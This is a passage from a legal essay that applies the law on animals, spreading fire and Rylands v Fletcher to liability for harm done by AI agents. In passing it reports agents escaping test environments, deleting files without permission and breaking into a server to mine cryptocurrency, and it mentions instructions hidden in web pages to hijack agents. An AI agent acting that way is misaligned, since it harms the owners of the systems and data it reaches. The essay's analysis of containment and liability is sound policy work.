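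| France | Strict liability | Strict liability | Keeper pays |
| Germany | Strict liability | Strict liability for pets; keepers of working animals can prove that they took care | Keeper pays, unless the horses were working animals |

The German exception protects farmers, but it would be a poor model for AI. Businesses run most of the AI agents that could do serious damage, so the lenient rule would cover most of them. A hobbyist running an agent at home would face strict liability, even though businesses are usually better able to insure and to pass on the cost. Unlike the German rule, Tilley's theory is stricter on guard dogs than on pets.

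### Controls before the harm

Besides making owners pay damages after an injury, the law in some places also regulates the animal beforehand. Multnomah County in Oregon, which includes most of Portland, classifies dangerous dogs by what each dog has done, regardless of breed. The levels run from a loose dog that threatens people up to one that kills or seriously injures someone. The owner's duties rise with the level, from keeping the dog off other people's property to housing it in a secure enclosure and muzzling it in public. At the highest level, the county can have the dog put down. An owner whose dog stays out of trouble for long enough can ask for the restrictions to end. This system is the regulatory counterpart of graduated liability. Like the free bite rule, it leaves a gap because its restrictions don't apply to a dog with no record.

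British law regulates the keeping of exotic animals before any incident occurs. Parliament passed the Dangerous Wild Animals Act 1976 in response to a 1970s fashion for keeping lions and tigers as pets. The Act lists the animals it covers, and anyone who wants to keep one privately needs a licence from the local council. Before the council grants a licence, a vet must inspect the premises, and the council must be satisfied that the applicant is suitable and the animal's accommodation is secure. The licence names the place where the keeper must normally hold the animal. The keeper must also have insurance against damage to other people.

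The 1976 Act complements the strict liability in the 1971 Act. Shavell's work suggests that compulsory insurance encourages care only if someone can observe whether the keeper is careful. Under the 1976 Act, an inspector checks the cage before the keeper gets the animal. The Act's list also means that courts don't have to decide which species are dangerous. Lawmakers have to keep the list up to date, which is easy enough for big cats but would be much harder for AI models, because developers replace them within months.

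### Adapting the Animals Act to AI agents

The idea of applying animal law to AI is at least a decade old. Scherer (2016), in *Digital Analogues (Intro)*, suggested that courts might treat especially risky systems, such as autonomous weapons, like wild animals, and harmless systems, or those with a proven safety record, like domestic ones. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, proposes a new law modelled on the Animals Act. The user would be the agent's keeper. An agent could count as a dangerous species if it had known criminal tendencies or no safeguards, or if it ran on an open-source model that did not meet standards for adversarial testing. A user who knew of the danger and lost control of the agent would be responsible for the harm, whatever they had intended.

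Krook concedes that if an agent has never behaved dangerously before, its user would not know of any danger and so would not be liable. If agents misbehave at random, users will seldom have any warning.

The concession is too broad, because it adds a knowledge requirement to the part of the Act that has none. The keeper of a tiger is liable whether or not they knew tigers were dangerous. If a legislature put a class of agents in that category, their keepers would be liable even for agents with a clean record, just as the circus was liable for its good-tempered elephant. Even if agents counted as domestic animals, *Welsh v Stokes* suggests that a user would be liable for behaviour they knew to be typical of such agents, even if their own agent had never shown it. Krook's worry is justified only for behaviour that nobody has seen in any comparable agent, like the cow's leap over the cattle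 grid.

Making the user the keeper is also questionable. Under the Act, a keeper is someone who owns or possesses the animal. Someone who pays a developer for access to a model neither owns nor possesses it, since the model stays on the developer's servers. A person who downloads a model and runs it on their own computer is much more like a keeper. An animal can have several keepers at once, so an adapted law could cover both the company that holds the model and the business that uses it.

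### Species, individual or trained animal

The Act depends on comparing an animal with its species, and it is not obvious what an AI agent's species would be. One could treat each model as a species and each running copy as an animal, but the test for a dangerous species then gives odd answers. If "commonly domesticated" means that many people use the model, popularity alone would remove strict liability, however dangerous the model was. Shavell criticises the American requirement that an activity be uncommon for the same reason. The second part of the test concerns how severe the damage is likely to be, which for an agent depends on its surroundings. A tiger is dangerous wherever it is kept, but the same AI model may be harmless when it can only draft emails and dangerous when it can run commands on a hospital's servers. A workable law would have to classify the model together with the tools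 and access that its keeper gives it.

If the agent counts as domestic, whether its behaviour is abnormal depends on what we treat as its species. Suppose a model deletes files without permission more often than its competitors do. Each copy behaves normally for that model but abnormally for AI agents in general. On the broader comparison, it is like the horse that dreaded farm machinery, and its keeper is liable once they know of the tendency. The broader comparison makes more sense for victims and gives developers a reason not to fall behind the rest of the industry. However, if all AI agents were equally dangerous, none would count as abnormal. *Mirvahedy* partly addresses this problem by including behaviour that is normal only in certain circumstances. An agent that breaks rules only when it has no permitted way to finish its task would be much like a horse that bolts only when frightened.

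Some agents do resemble individuals, because a memory of earlier work or further training by a user may give them habits that other copies lack. Krook finds the same ambiguity between instance and model when considering whether to punish AI systems. Punishing one instance is pointless if the user can open a new chat, and punishing the whole model penalises copies that did nothing. The ambiguity matters less for damages, because the keeper pays either way.

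In *Draper v Hodder* (1972), seven Jack Russell terriers ran into a neighbour's property and bit a small child more than a hundred times. There was no evidence that any of them had attacked a person before, but the keeper was still negligent because he knew the dogs roamed as a pack and should have realised what a pack might do to a child. Krook reports similar concerns about AI agents that are safe individually but not when they work together. Someone who runs hundreds of agents could not rely on each one's good record.

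English law deals poorly with trained animals, which may seem the closest match to AI models because developers train models much as handlers train dogs. In *Gloster v Greater Manchester Police* (2000), a police dog slipped his collar and bit an officer instead of the suspect. One of the judges held that the second condition failed because the ability to respond to training is normal in German shepherds at all times. The same reasoning would exempt an AI developer from strict liability for the behaviour that its training had produced, so the claim would depend on negligence. This result is hard to defend, because the developer chose the training and has far more influence over what a model is like than a handler has over a dog.

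### What test results would do to a keeper's knowledge

Developers test their models before release, partly to see whether an agent breaks rules or tries to escape its test environment. Under the Act's third condition, the results would often establish what the developer knew. If an employee in charge of the system saw it escape, the company would be treated as knowing, even if no manager read the report. An outside tester's discovery would count only once it reached the company. Published results would give a user knowledge only if the user read them, because the English rule requires actual knowledge.

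Rare behaviour is harder to classify as a characteristic of an animal. In *Turnbull v Warrener*, a horse ignored its rider when it wore a new kind of bridle. According to the bridle's manual, fewer than 1% of horses reacted this way, and two of the three judges doubted that something so rare could be a characteristic. By the same reasoning, if an AI agent leaves its permitted network in 4 of 1,000 test runs, each escape is a freak event. But the rider took out one horse, whereas a developer might run the agent a million times and should then expect about 4,000 escapes. A sensible legal test would use the number of incidents expected across the whole deployment, not the odds in a single run.

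A good result would give a keeper only limited protection. In *Welsh v Stokes*, the court relied on how horses generally behave, despite the spotless record of the horse involved, Ivor. Krook describes an agent at the Chinese company Alibaba that broke into a server during training to mine cryptocurrency, though nobody had asked it to and its task did not require it. Once such reports are widely known, a business that runs a similar agent can hardly claim that it did not know agents did such things. It could still argue that its own model differs from those agents as one species differs from another.

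Lord Scott noticed in *Mirvahedy* that the third condition favours a keeper who knows nothing about animals over an experienced one. This is a serious defect for AI, because developers gain knowledge through testing, which costs money. A developer that found dangerous behaviour by testing would be liable for it, but could have pleaded ignorance had it not looked. The American phrase "reason to know" reduces the problem a little, since it covers a keeper who ignores facts already in front of them, but it may not cover one who never gathered the facts. The dangerous-species rule removes the problem, because the keeper is liable with or without knowledge and so can only gain by finding the fault before it causes harm. A legal duty to test would also work, if a regulator could tell a serious test from a token one.

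### Lior's objections

Lior (2020), in *AI Entities as AI Agents*, rejects the animal analogy and prefers to treat AI systems like employees, whose employers are liable for what they do (a later section discusses this). The distinction between wild and domestic animals matters, despite the objection that both categories lead to strict liability in the end, because the owner of a domestic animal becomes strictly liable only after some warning that it is dangerous. In Scherer's example of a pet that kills two of a neighbour's chickens, the owner of a wolf pays even if it had always been tame, while the owner of a Chihuahua with no history of violence probably owes nothing. The treatment of first incidents matters for AI agents because the first might be the most expensive.

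Lior also argues that sorting AI systems into wild and domestic would be arbitrary, because people have trained all of them for some purpose, which technically makes them all domesticated, and their reasoning is too opaque to inspect for a vicious tendency. This objection has more force, and the difficulty of defining a species supports it. But courts have always judged animals by how they and others like them have behaved, and developers can observe an agent's behaviour under controlled conditions thousands of times, which nobody could do with a horse. A legislature could also draw the line by listing dangerous capabilities, as the 1976 Act lists animals. Any such line would be somewhat arbitrary, as was the rule that classed camels as domestic and zebras as wild.

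AI systems can be compared to animals even if they exist only to serve human purposes and, unlike animals, have no needs or desires of their own. People bred oxen and sheepdogs for human purposes too, and the law of animals has always dealt with creatures that don't behave as their keepers want. The owner of a server suffers the same harm whether an agent breaks into it because it has desires or because its training went wrong.

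Finally, Lior points out that users, manufacturers and hackers can all control an AI system, so it lacks an animal's real independence. A hacker can, for example, hide instructions in a web page that an agent will read. *Behrens* shows that animal law can deal with outside interference. A stranger's dog provoked the elephant, and the circus still had to pay because it had chosen to walk elephants past the booth. Applied to AI, that rule would make keepers pay for harm that hackers provoke. Some would find this too harsh when the attack was sophisticated, but it would give keepers a strong reason not to give an easily manipulated agent access to anything valuable.

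## Fire that spreads to a neighbour's land

Everyone knows that fire is dangerous, so courts never had to ask whether its keeper knew, as they did with dogs and horses. The dispute was over whether someone who had been careful with a fire should still pay for the damage it caused. English law began close to strict liability and moved most of the way to negligence over six centuries.

### From the custom of the realm to the 1774 Act

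Lawyers trace the old rule on spreading fire to *Beaulieu v Finglam* (1401). The "custom of the realm" obliged people to keep their fires safe, and a householder was liable for a fire that spread next door even if a servant or guest had lit it. Estates Gazette's *We didn't start the fire* links the rule to life before insurance, when somebody had to bear the loss. Claimants accused the defendant of keeping the fire *negligenter*, but Steele and Merkin, in *Insurance between neighbours*, report that the word probably served to exclude fires that a stranger had caused or that had spread by misadventure, rather than to allege negligence in the modern sense.

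In *Turberville v Stamp* (1697), a fire lit to burn off stubble crossed into the next field and burned the claimant's clothes. The defendant's lawyer argued that the custom covered only fires in a house, but the court held that people must guard a fire in a field as carefully as one indoors.

Ten years later Parliament barred claims against anyone in whose house a fire "accidentally" began. The Fires Prevention (Metropolis) Act 1774 extended this protection to other buildings and to land, and despite the Act's name the protection still applies throughout England and Wales. It seems an odd rule for an Act meant to prevent fires. Steele and Merkin admit that its purpose is obscure, but point out that fire insurance then meant insuring one's own property. Barring claims against neighbours gave owners more reason to buy it.

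Judges then narrowed the Act. In *Filliter v Phippard* (1847), Lord Denman held that a negligent fire is not an accidental one, since the Act would otherwise encourage carelessness. In *Musgrove v Pandelis* (1919), a car caught fire in a garage and the flames spread to the rooms above. The Court of Appeal went further than Lord Denman. It treated a car with petrol in its tank as a dangerous thing under *Rylands v Fletcher*, the escaping-water case discussed in the next section, and held that the Act did not protect against that kind of strict liability.

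### The tyres that stayed where they were

Mark Stannard fitted tyres on a trading estate in Hereford. A fire, probably electrical, reached his stock of tyres and spread to the premises of his neighbour, Robert Gore. According to Crown Office Chambers' *Court of Appeal judgment on Rylands v Fletcher strict liability* (2012), the trial judge found no negligence in how the fire started or spread, but still held Stannard liable. UK Human Rights Blog's *Why is the Law of Fire like a student fridge?* (2012) reports that the judge considered the way Stannard stored the tyres an exceptional risk if fire broke out and an unusual use of the land.

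In *Gore v Stannard (trading as Wyvern Tyres)* (2012), three Court of Appeal judges reversed the decision. Strict liability under *Rylands* requires the thing the defendant brought onto the land to escape. Stannard had brought tyres, which stayed on the land while the fire spread. New Law Journal's *Nuisance* (2012) summarises the ruling as saying that people seldom bring fire itself onto land unless they, or someone they are responsible for, start one deliberately or negligently. Even then, lighting a fire may be an ordinary use of the land, which *Rylands* does not cover.

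Lord Justice Lewison would also have applied the 1774 Act. He reasoned that if *Rylands* generalised older liabilities, including the one for fire, the Act should limit it in the same way. If *Rylands* created a new liability, judges should not have created one that Parliament had already ruled out. His two colleagues thought that the Act did not reach *Rylands* claims. Steele and Merkin find Lewison's approach potentially more satisfactory because it depends on the Act's purpose rather than on what counts as an escape, although nobody can now establish that purpose.

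Lord Justice Ward concluded that people should insure their own premises against fire, which Gore had reportedly not done. Property insurance costs less than a lawsuit, and Steele and Merkin add that a duty to compensate neighbours leads both sides to buy cover for the same fire.

That argument is weaker for AI agents. Fire insurance is old and almost universal, but a small firm whose records an agent deletes may well have no policy that covers the loss. The reasoning about escape would cause more trouble. When an agent running on its developer's servers breaks into another company's computers, it sends out commands, but the model stays on the servers, just as Stannard's tyres stayed on his premises. A court that followed *Stannard* literally could decide that nothing the developer kept had escaped.

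### Sparks from locomotives

American courts mostly rejected the old custom and required negligence, and in New York even negligence was not always enough to establish liability. In July 1854, a badly run or maintained engine set fire to its railway's woodshed in Syracuse. Heat and sparks destroyed a house 130 feet away, and more houses then burned. The owner of the first house sued and lost in *Ryan v. New York Central R.R. Co* (1866), where the New York Court of Appeals considered the loss too remote from the burning of the shed. Under this reasoning, a careless person pays for the first building the fire reaches but not for those that catch fire from it. Judge Hunt feared that no one could bear liability for a whole burned neighbourhood. He also observed that people can insure their own houses but not their neighbours'.

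A later law review note, *Negligence—Proximate Cause—Spreading Fires*, describes New York's test of causation as stricter than any other state's. The test is a poor rule for anything that spreads, because the keeper pays a smaller share of the damage as the disaster grows. Under it, if an AI agent broke into one company's network and used it to enter a second company's, only the first company could claim.

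In Massachusetts, an 1837 statute made railways pay for fires from their engines unless they proved they had taken due care, and in 1840 the legislature removed that defence. In 1847 the state's highest court applied the 1840 version to a building across the street from the one the sparks first set alight, the kind of loss that *Ryan* later excluded.

Missouri passed a similar law in March 1887, and that August a locomotive set a fire that destroyed a house and barn in St. Louis County. The railway argued that the state could not constitutionally make it pay for running a lawful business carefully. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument in *St. Louis and San Francisco Railway Company v. Mathews* (1897). The Court reasoned that when neither side is at fault, a legislature may put the loss on the company that creates the danger for its own profit, since the landowner has no control over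 the engines. The statute also allowed railways to insure other people's property along their lines, which addressed Judge Hunt's point about insurance.

English railways escaped strict liability in another way. Once Parliament had authorised a company to use locomotives, the courts held it liable for damage from sparks only if it was negligent. In 1868 a Welsh railway lost this protection because its Act authorised a railway but did not mention locomotives. Twelve years later the Court of Appeal held the user of a steam engine on a public road strictly liable, because the Acts regulating such engines expressly preserved claims for damage. Lord Justice Bramwell added that a machine that earns too little to pay for the damage it does ought not to run. Shavell made essentially the same argument about activity levels a century later. These cases suggest that if a statute licensing AI developers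 does not state whether they remain strictly liable, a court may infer that they do not.

### Burning on purpose

Lawmakers sometimes want landowners to light fires. *Prescribed burns* are planned fires that renew pasture, maintain habitats and clear the dead wood and brush that would feed a wildfire. About 99% stay within the intended area, according to *Legal barriers to effective ecosystem management* (Wonkka, Rogers and Kreuter, 2015). But a burn that escaped in Colorado in 2012 killed three people and did $11.3 million of property damage.

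American states apply three standards to escaped burns. A few, including Oklahoma and North Dakota, impose strict liability. Most require the victim to prove ordinary negligence. Florida and Georgia are the most lenient and require proof of *gross negligence*, which Florida defines as conduct so reckless that it amounts to conscious disregard for other people's lives, safety or rights.

A made-up example shows why a state might choose leniency. A burn is worth $2,500 to a landowner and saves the neighbours $3,000 in expected wildfire damage. Proper preparation costs $1,000 and leaves a 1% chance of an escape that does $200,000 of harm, an expected loss of $2,000. After these costs, society's expected gain is $2,500. Under strict liability the landowner would expect to lose $500, and so lets the brush build up. If a careful landowner owes nothing for an escape, the burn is worth $1,500 to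 the landowner and goes ahead. In theory ordinary negligence gives the same result, since the landowner took care. In practice landowners know that a jury will judge the firebreak after somebody's house has burned down, which may deter them from burning even if they take care.

Florida's legislature responded to that fear, and to the wildfires of 1998, by replacing ordinary negligence with gross negligence as the standard of liability for certified burners who follow the rules. The wildfires had been disastrous, partly because too much fuel had accumulated. At a conference of land managers in January 1999, the four most common reasons for not burning all concerned liability, as Brenner and Wade (2003) report in *Florida's Revised Prescribed Fire Law*.

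The Florida Senate's *Chapter 590 Forest Protection* (2025) sets out the conditions:

1. A burn manager who has completed the state's certification programme supervises on site until the burn is complete.
2. The manager has a written plan, called a prescription, before receiving permission to burn.
3. The landowner consents, and the Florida Forest Service authorises the burn before anyone lights it.
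4. The site has adequate firebreaks, and enough people and equipment to contain the fire.

A fire's escape on the day of the burn does not conclusively prove that the firebreaks were inadequate. If the fire stays inside the line during the authorised period and flares up later, the court presumes that the precautions were adequate unless the victim shows otherwise. The state can withdraw a burn manager's certificate. Anyone who lets an authorised fire escape also owes the cost of putting it out, and the exemption for certified burns does not mention that charge.

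This is graduated liability based on the keeper's precautions, whereas the Mishnah based it on the ox's record. Georgia's statute offers the same leniency but requires only a permit, and Wonkka and colleagues cite an appeal court ruling there that slight diligence is enough. Tennessee's House voted for a gross negligence standard in 2012, but the Senate took up the bill days after the Colorado deaths, and the bill's supporters settled for a training programme with an ordinary negligence standard. At the other extreme, Texas created a certificate with such a demanding insurance requirement that by 2002 nobody held one.

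### Evidence on escaped burns

Fire is one of the few areas with data on how liability rules affect escapes. The economist Jonathan Yoder (2008), in *Liability, regulation, and endogenous risk*, compared escaped burns across American states from 1970 to 2002. The figures below come from his working paper of the same title (Yoder, 2005). He used a federal database of about 380,000 wildfires, with a gap from 1986 to 1995, and picked out those that began as deliberate burns of vegetation or debris. He then compared states year by year, allowing for differences such as land values, population density and how many other wildfires each state had.

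On private land, states with strict liability had 12% fewer escaped fires than states with ordinary negligence, and the total cost of damage and firefighting was 92% lower. On federal land, where federal law applies to public employees instead of state liability rules, strict liability had no consistent effect. The federal fires serve as a check because, if strict-liability states merely had wetter weather or flatter ground, we would expect fewer and smaller escapes on federal land too.

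The estimated 12% fall in escapes is more believable than the 92% fall in damage. The data included only three strict-liability states. Yoder also used logarithms, and because zero has no logarithm, he entered a year without damage as 0.0001, which makes the change from a small loss to none look enormous. The same problem appears in his figures for land burned. Escapes were 12% fewer and each burned about 26% less land, which together would cut the total by about a third, yet he estimated a 97% fall in the total. The average saving was about $33,000 per state per year.

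The database also does not record how many burns people started. Strict liability may have made landowners more careful, or it may have stopped them burning, which would leave more fuel for wildfires. Yoder therefore warns against concluding that stricter laws are better.

To measure how liability rules affect deliberate burning, Wonkka and colleagues compared neighbouring counties across state borders in the southeastern United States, where climate and vegetation are similar but the liability standard changes. From 2008 to 2013, landowners who were liable only for gross negligence obtained permits to burn an average of 7.6% of private forest and range a year, compared with 4.1% across the border. Requirements such as written plans and certified managers made no detectable difference to how much people burned.

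Those requirements may also have made burning safer. Yoder found that, among fires started by private contractors in southern states, total damage was 56% lower under laws that set up certified burn managers, though the comparison rests on few states. Wonkka and colleagues summarise his published results as showing that states with a gross negligence standard had more escapes but no higher costs. Florida's bargain therefore seems to have increased burning without a large increase in harm, although the victims of a careful burner's fire still receive no compensation.

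### California's power lines

California makes its electric utilities pay for property that their equipment burns, even when the utility is not at fault. The rule comes from the state constitution, which requires compensation when a public use damages private property. Appeal courts have applied it to investor-owned utilities since 1999, partly because they reasoned that a utility can spread the loss among its customers. But a utility needs its regulator's permission to raise prices. In 2017 the California Public Utilities Commission refused to let San Diego Gas & Electric recover $379 million from customers for fires in 2007, because it found that the company had not managed its equipment prudently.

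In November 2018 a worn hook on an old transmission line belonging to Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) broke and started the Camp Fire, which killed 85 people and destroyed most of the town of Paradise. PG&E filed for bankruptcy in January 2019, facing potential liabilities of more than $30 billion from the fires of 2017 and 2018. It later pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter, so a negligence rule would probably not have protected it from liability. Its settlement included $13.5 billion for a victims' trust, half of it in PG&E shares. The trust could pay victims only part of what they were owed, so even a company worth tens of billions of dollars was judgment-proof for the rest.

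Assembly Bill 1054, which California passed in July 2019, changed who pays in the end for fires caused by utilities, but left the utilities' liability to victims unchanged. Customers and shareholders each provide about half of a fund of roughly $21 billion. When a participating utility's equipment causes more than about $1 billion of claims in a year, the fund covers the excess. The Commission then decides whether the utility acted reasonably, and the utility must repay the fund if it did not.

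At this stage, the Commission presumes that a utility with a safety certificate acted reasonably until someone raises serious doubt. Certification also caps what the utility must repay over three years at 20% of its equity in transmission and distribution, unless the utility consciously disregarded other people's safety. A utility without a certificate has to prove that it acted reasonably, and its repayments are not capped. Certificates last a year. To get one, a utility needs an approved wildfire plan that it is carrying out, a safety committee on its board and executive pay that depends on safety.

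California's arrangement is better for victims than Florida's. Both states give financial protection to a burner who passes inspection, but in Florida the victim of a careful burner's fire bears the loss. California's fund covers that loss, and the victim need not prove fault to recover for property damage.

The certificate is only as reliable as the inspection behind it, much of which concerns plans and committees. In 2022 the State Auditor criticised officials for approving the wildfire plans of some utilities that had not shown they were setting the right priorities. Southern California Edison held a valid certificate in January 2025, when the Eaton fire destroyed more than 9,000 buildings. The company has acknowledged that its equipment may have started the fire. The losses threatened to exhaust the fund, and later that year the legislature arranged for up to $18 billion more.

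### Inspecting an AI developer's precautions

Some proposals, covered in a later section, would give AI developers a similar defence if they hold a certificate. Florida's version works because a forester can walk the firebreak and count the fire engines, and everyone can see whether the fire crossed the line. An AI agent has no visible boundary, so the developer would have to record before a run which machines, accounts and tools the agent may use. Whether it escaped would then be a question of fact. Investigators of the Camp Fire found a broken hook, but an agent's activity logs might be the only evidence it leaves, so they would have to be stored where neither the agent nor its developer could alter them.

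An inspector would also have to test the containment itself, because just reading the developer's safety policy would repeat the weakness of California's certificate. Outside testers would need access to the system as the developer runs it, and time to try to get an agent out. Florida authorises individual burns, while California certifies a utility for a year. An AI developer may replace the model or give it new tools within weeks, so a certificate for an AI system should lapse whenever such a change could affect containment.

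Proving that the precautions work is the hardest part. Foresters have long experience of how fire behaves at a firebreak, but nobody has a comparable record of which safeguards contain a capable AI agent. An inspector could truthfully certify that a developer had installed every recommended safeguard, and the agent might still escape. Until such a record exists, certification should reduce what a developer repays to a shared fund, as in California, but should not affect the victim's claim.

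## The burst reservoir and the rule for abnormally dangerous activities

*Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), the case behind the arguments over the burning car and the burning tyres, began when John Rylands and his partner hired an engineer and a contractor to build a reservoir for their Lancashire cotton mill. The workmen found five old mine shafts in its bed, filled with soil, but did not know that the shafts joined disused tunnels leading to a coal mine that Thomas Fletcher was working nearby. When the reservoir began to fill, the water broke through the shafts and flooded the mine. The mine flooded twice, in 1860 and 1861, before Fletcher closed it, as the barrister David Hart recounts in UK Human Rights Blog's *Leaky sandboxes and bursting reservoirs* (2026).

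According to the judgment reprinted in Open Casebook's *Strict Liability (For Animals and Abnormally Dangerous Activities)*, the engineer and the contractor had been careless about the shafts. People who hire independent contractors are not usually liable for the contractors' negligence. But the House of Lords held Rylands and his partner liable, even though they had taken no part in the work and did not know it was unsafe.

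The Lords adopted a rule that Mr Justice Blackburn had stated in the court below. Anyone who brings onto their land something "likely to do mischief if it escapes" must keep it in at their peril. A claimant has to show four things:

1. The defendant brought the thing onto the land and kept it there for their own purposes. Water that gathers naturally does not count.
2. The thing was likely to do mischief if it escaped.
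3. It did escape. In *Read v Lyons* (1947), a shell exploded inside a munitions factory and injured an inspector, who lost her case because nothing had left the premises.
4. The defendant was making a "non-natural" use of the land. Lord Cairns added this on appeal, and judges have argued about its meaning ever since.

Blackburn presented the rule as a summary of older rules about straying cattle, leaking privies and the fumes from alkali works. In each case the injured neighbour had done nothing, and no harm would have happened if the defendant had not brought the thing onto his land. Blackburn would excuse the defendant if the victim was at fault, and perhaps if the escape was an act of God.

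In 1984 the legal historian A. W. B. Simpson offered another explanation, that two recent dam bursts in England had influenced the judges. One flood killed about 80 people in the early 1850s, and the collapse of the Dale Dyke dam near Sheffield killed 238 in 1864, while Fletcher's case was still in the courts. Hart compares the atmosphere to that of deciding a new point of law on industrial explosions just after the Buncefield oil depot blew up in 2005. The evidence is circumstantial, since neither of the Lords who gave judgment mentioned the disasters. Rylands's reservoir was so small that today's reservoir legislation would not cover it.

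### Cutting the rule back

Later judges limited the rule in several ways. In *Rickards v Lothian* (1913), a vandal made a washbasin overflow and the water ruined a dealer's books two floors below. The claim failed because a stranger had caused the flood and because ordinary plumbing is a natural use of a building. The circus in *Behrens* could not escape liability by blaming a stranger when someone else's dog upset its elephant. If a hacker hijacked an AI agent, its developer would therefore be much better off under *Rylands* than under the law of animals.

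*Cambridge Water v Eastern Counties Leather* (1994) added a requirement that the kind of damage be foreseeable. For years, workers at a tannery had spilled small amounts of a cleaning solvent, which seeped through the concrete floor and travelled more than a mile underground to a borehole that supplied drinking water. New water standards then made the borehole unusable, and the water company spent about £1 million replacing it. The House of Lords rejected the claim because nobody could have foreseen this kind of damage when the spills happened. A reasonable supervisor would have worried only that a big spill might overcome somebody with fumes. Hart notes, though, that a claimant need not show that anyone could have foreseen how the damage would come about.

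The Lords considered abolishing the rule in *Transco v Stockport* (2003) but kept it for exceptional dangers. A council's pipe carrying water to a block of flats had leaked unnoticed for some time. The water washed away an embankment and left a gas main unsupported, and the gas company spent about £94,000 making it safe. The company recovered nothing, because supplying water to flats is ordinary. Lord Bingham said the rule applies only if the defendant had reason to recognise that an escape would be exceptionally dangerous, however unlikely it seemed. Under his test, a developer's confidence that an agent could not get out would be no defence.

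*Transco* also confirmed that the rule protects only interests in land, and so does not cover personal injury. Families of people drowned by a burst dam could not claim for the deaths under the rule, although such disasters may have inspired it.

Australia went further in *Burnie Port Authority v General Jones* (1994), where the High Court abolished the separate rule by five votes to two and made *Rylands* part of negligence law. A contractor's welding had set fire to packaged insulation at a cold store, and the fire ruined another company's frozen vegetables. The port authority still had to pay, because the court held that an occupier who lets someone do dangerous work on the premises cannot pass the duty of care to a contractor. Fletcher would probably have won under that rule too, since Rylands's contractors were careless, but a victim of an escape that nobody could reasonably have prevented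 would lose.

### India after Bhopal

India's Supreme Court thought *Rylands* was too lenient. In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal killed thousands of people. A year later, a chemical plant in Delhi leaked oleum, a concentrated form of sulphuric acid, while the court was hearing a petition about the plant from the lawyer M. C. Mehta. In *M. C. Mehta v Union of India* (1987), Chief Justice Bhagwati declined to follow a rule that English judges had made in the nineteenth century. He held that a company running a hazardous industry must compensate everyone an accident harms, with none of the exceptions to *Rylands*. Under this rule, called absolute liability, the defendant cannot blame a stranger or an act of God, so Union Carbide's claim that a saboteur had caused the Bhopal leak would have been no defence.

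Bhagwati reasoned that the company profits from the hazard and that it alone has the resources to discover the danger and guard against it. Both reasons apply fairly well to AI developers. He also held that larger and wealthier companies should pay more compensation, so that it deters them. This is harder to defend, because in Shavell's model the right damages equal the harm. Charging a rich developer more than a start-up for the same break-in would encourage risky work to move to start-ups, which are less likely to be able to pay for a disaster.

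The court did not order the Delhi company to pay, and left the victims to bring their own claims. Union Carbide settled the Bhopal litigation for $470 million in 1989, so no court applied the new rule to the disaster that had prompted it. In 1996 the Supreme Court applied the rule to chemical companies that had poisoned the soil and water around a village in Rajasthan.

### The American factors

American judges at first disliked *Rylands*. New York's highest court refused to follow it in an 1873 case about a paper mill's boiler that exploded and flew through several of a neighbour's buildings. The same year, New Hampshire's court objected that under such a rule a spark from a household chimney could ruin a careful family. Opinion changed slowly, beginning with blasting. By 2009, when Maine's highest court dropped its negligence rule for blasting, at least 41 states had adopted some form of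 strict liability for it. In the Maine case, a family's basement floor had sunk by up to three inches after more than 100 blasts near the home. An expert testified that even blasts within the official limits could do damage. The court concluded that the people who benefit from blasting should bear the cost of such damage.

The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1977) calls such activities abnormally dangerous and gives courts six factors to weigh:

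1. how likely the activity is to harm people, land or belongings;
2. how great the harm is likely to be;
3. whether reasonable care can eliminate the risk;
4. how far the activity is from common usage;
5. whether the place is inappropriate for it;
6. how far its dangers outweigh its value to the community.

Strict liability covers only the kind of harm that makes an activity abnormally dangerous. If a lorry loaded with dynamite runs over a pedestrian without exploding, strict liability does not apply, and the case is treated as an ordinary traffic accident.

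Two cases from Washington State show how the factors work. In 1967 a trailer carrying 4,800 gallons of petrol broke loose from its lorry and overturned on the road below. Carol House, who was 17, drove into the spill and burned to death. A jury cleared the haulage company of negligence, but in 1972 the state's Supreme Court held it strictly liable. The court reasoned that no amount of care makes such a load safe at motorway speeds and that a fire usually destroys the evidence of what went wrong.

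In 1984 the same court refused to impose strict liability for a gas pipe that leaked into a house, where a man set off an explosion by lighting a stove. Gas is also explosive, but inspections and the smell that companies add to it keep the danger low, and gas pipes run under almost every town.

The *Restatement (Third)*, reproduced in Lewis & Clark Law School's teaching materials, cut the test to two requirements. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage. Defendants can easily defeat the second requirement by showing that the activity is common. Shavell (2018), in *A Fundamental Error in the Law of Torts*, lists activities that at least some courts have classed as common, including fireworks displays, transporting hazardous substances and operating a dam. An activity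 that only one company carries on, such as supplying electricity, can still be common if it is pervasive in the community. Shavell found no other country that restricts strict liability in this way.

### Posner and the leaking tank car

The most influential decision on the six factors is *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v American Cyanamid* (1990). In January 1979 a railway tank car holding 20,000 gallons of acrylonitrile, a flammable and toxic chemical, began leaking at a yard in the suburbs of Chicago. American Cyanamid had made the chemical and was shipping it to one of its own plants. About 4,000 gallons escaped, and some 3,000 residents had to leave their homes. Nobody was hurt. The state ordered the small railway that ran the yard to clean up, which cost it nearly $1 million, and the railway sued Cyanamid.

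*Strict Liability versus Negligence in Indiana Harbor* (Sykes, 2007) compares the two judgments that followed. The trial judge ruled for the railway, mainly because a residential area was the wrong place for such a cargo. The appeal court reversed the decision in an opinion by Richard Posner, who was also a leading scholar of the economics of law.

Posner started with the third factor. If care can prevent an accident, liability for negligence should be enough to deter it. Strict liability is useful when care cannot prevent the accident and the better response is to move the activity or, as in Shavell's model, do less of it. Acrylonitrile does not eat through steel. The car leaked because somebody had failed to maintain or inspect it properly, and with proper care the danger of a spill was negligible.

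He then considered whether Cyanamid should have sent the chemical by another route. American railways meet in big cities, so a detour would often mean a longer journey on worse track. He suggested that the houses, rather than the chemical, might be in the wrong place, and compared living beside the yard to building a home between the runways of O'Hare airport.

Posner's last main point was that the railway had sued the wrong kind of defendant. In the part of the opinion reprinted in Open Casebook's *Modern Strict Liability*, he says that abnormal danger is a property of activities, not of substances. The activity here was carrying acrylonitrile through a city, but Cyanamid was the manufacturer. A company is not strictly liable merely because its product is dangerous when someone else handles it.

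Sykes thinks the outcome was sensible but the reasoning was weak. Posner assumed that if somebody must have been careless, a negligence suit would identify them. But when the case went back to the trial court, the court denied the railway's request for judgment on negligence, because Cyanamid produced some evidence that debris on the track or vandals might have damaged the car. Several companies had handled the car, and a victim in such a case may be unable to prove which one was at fault. Sykes also does not think that a large remaining risk settles who should bear it, because victims' choices matter too, as in Shavell's model.

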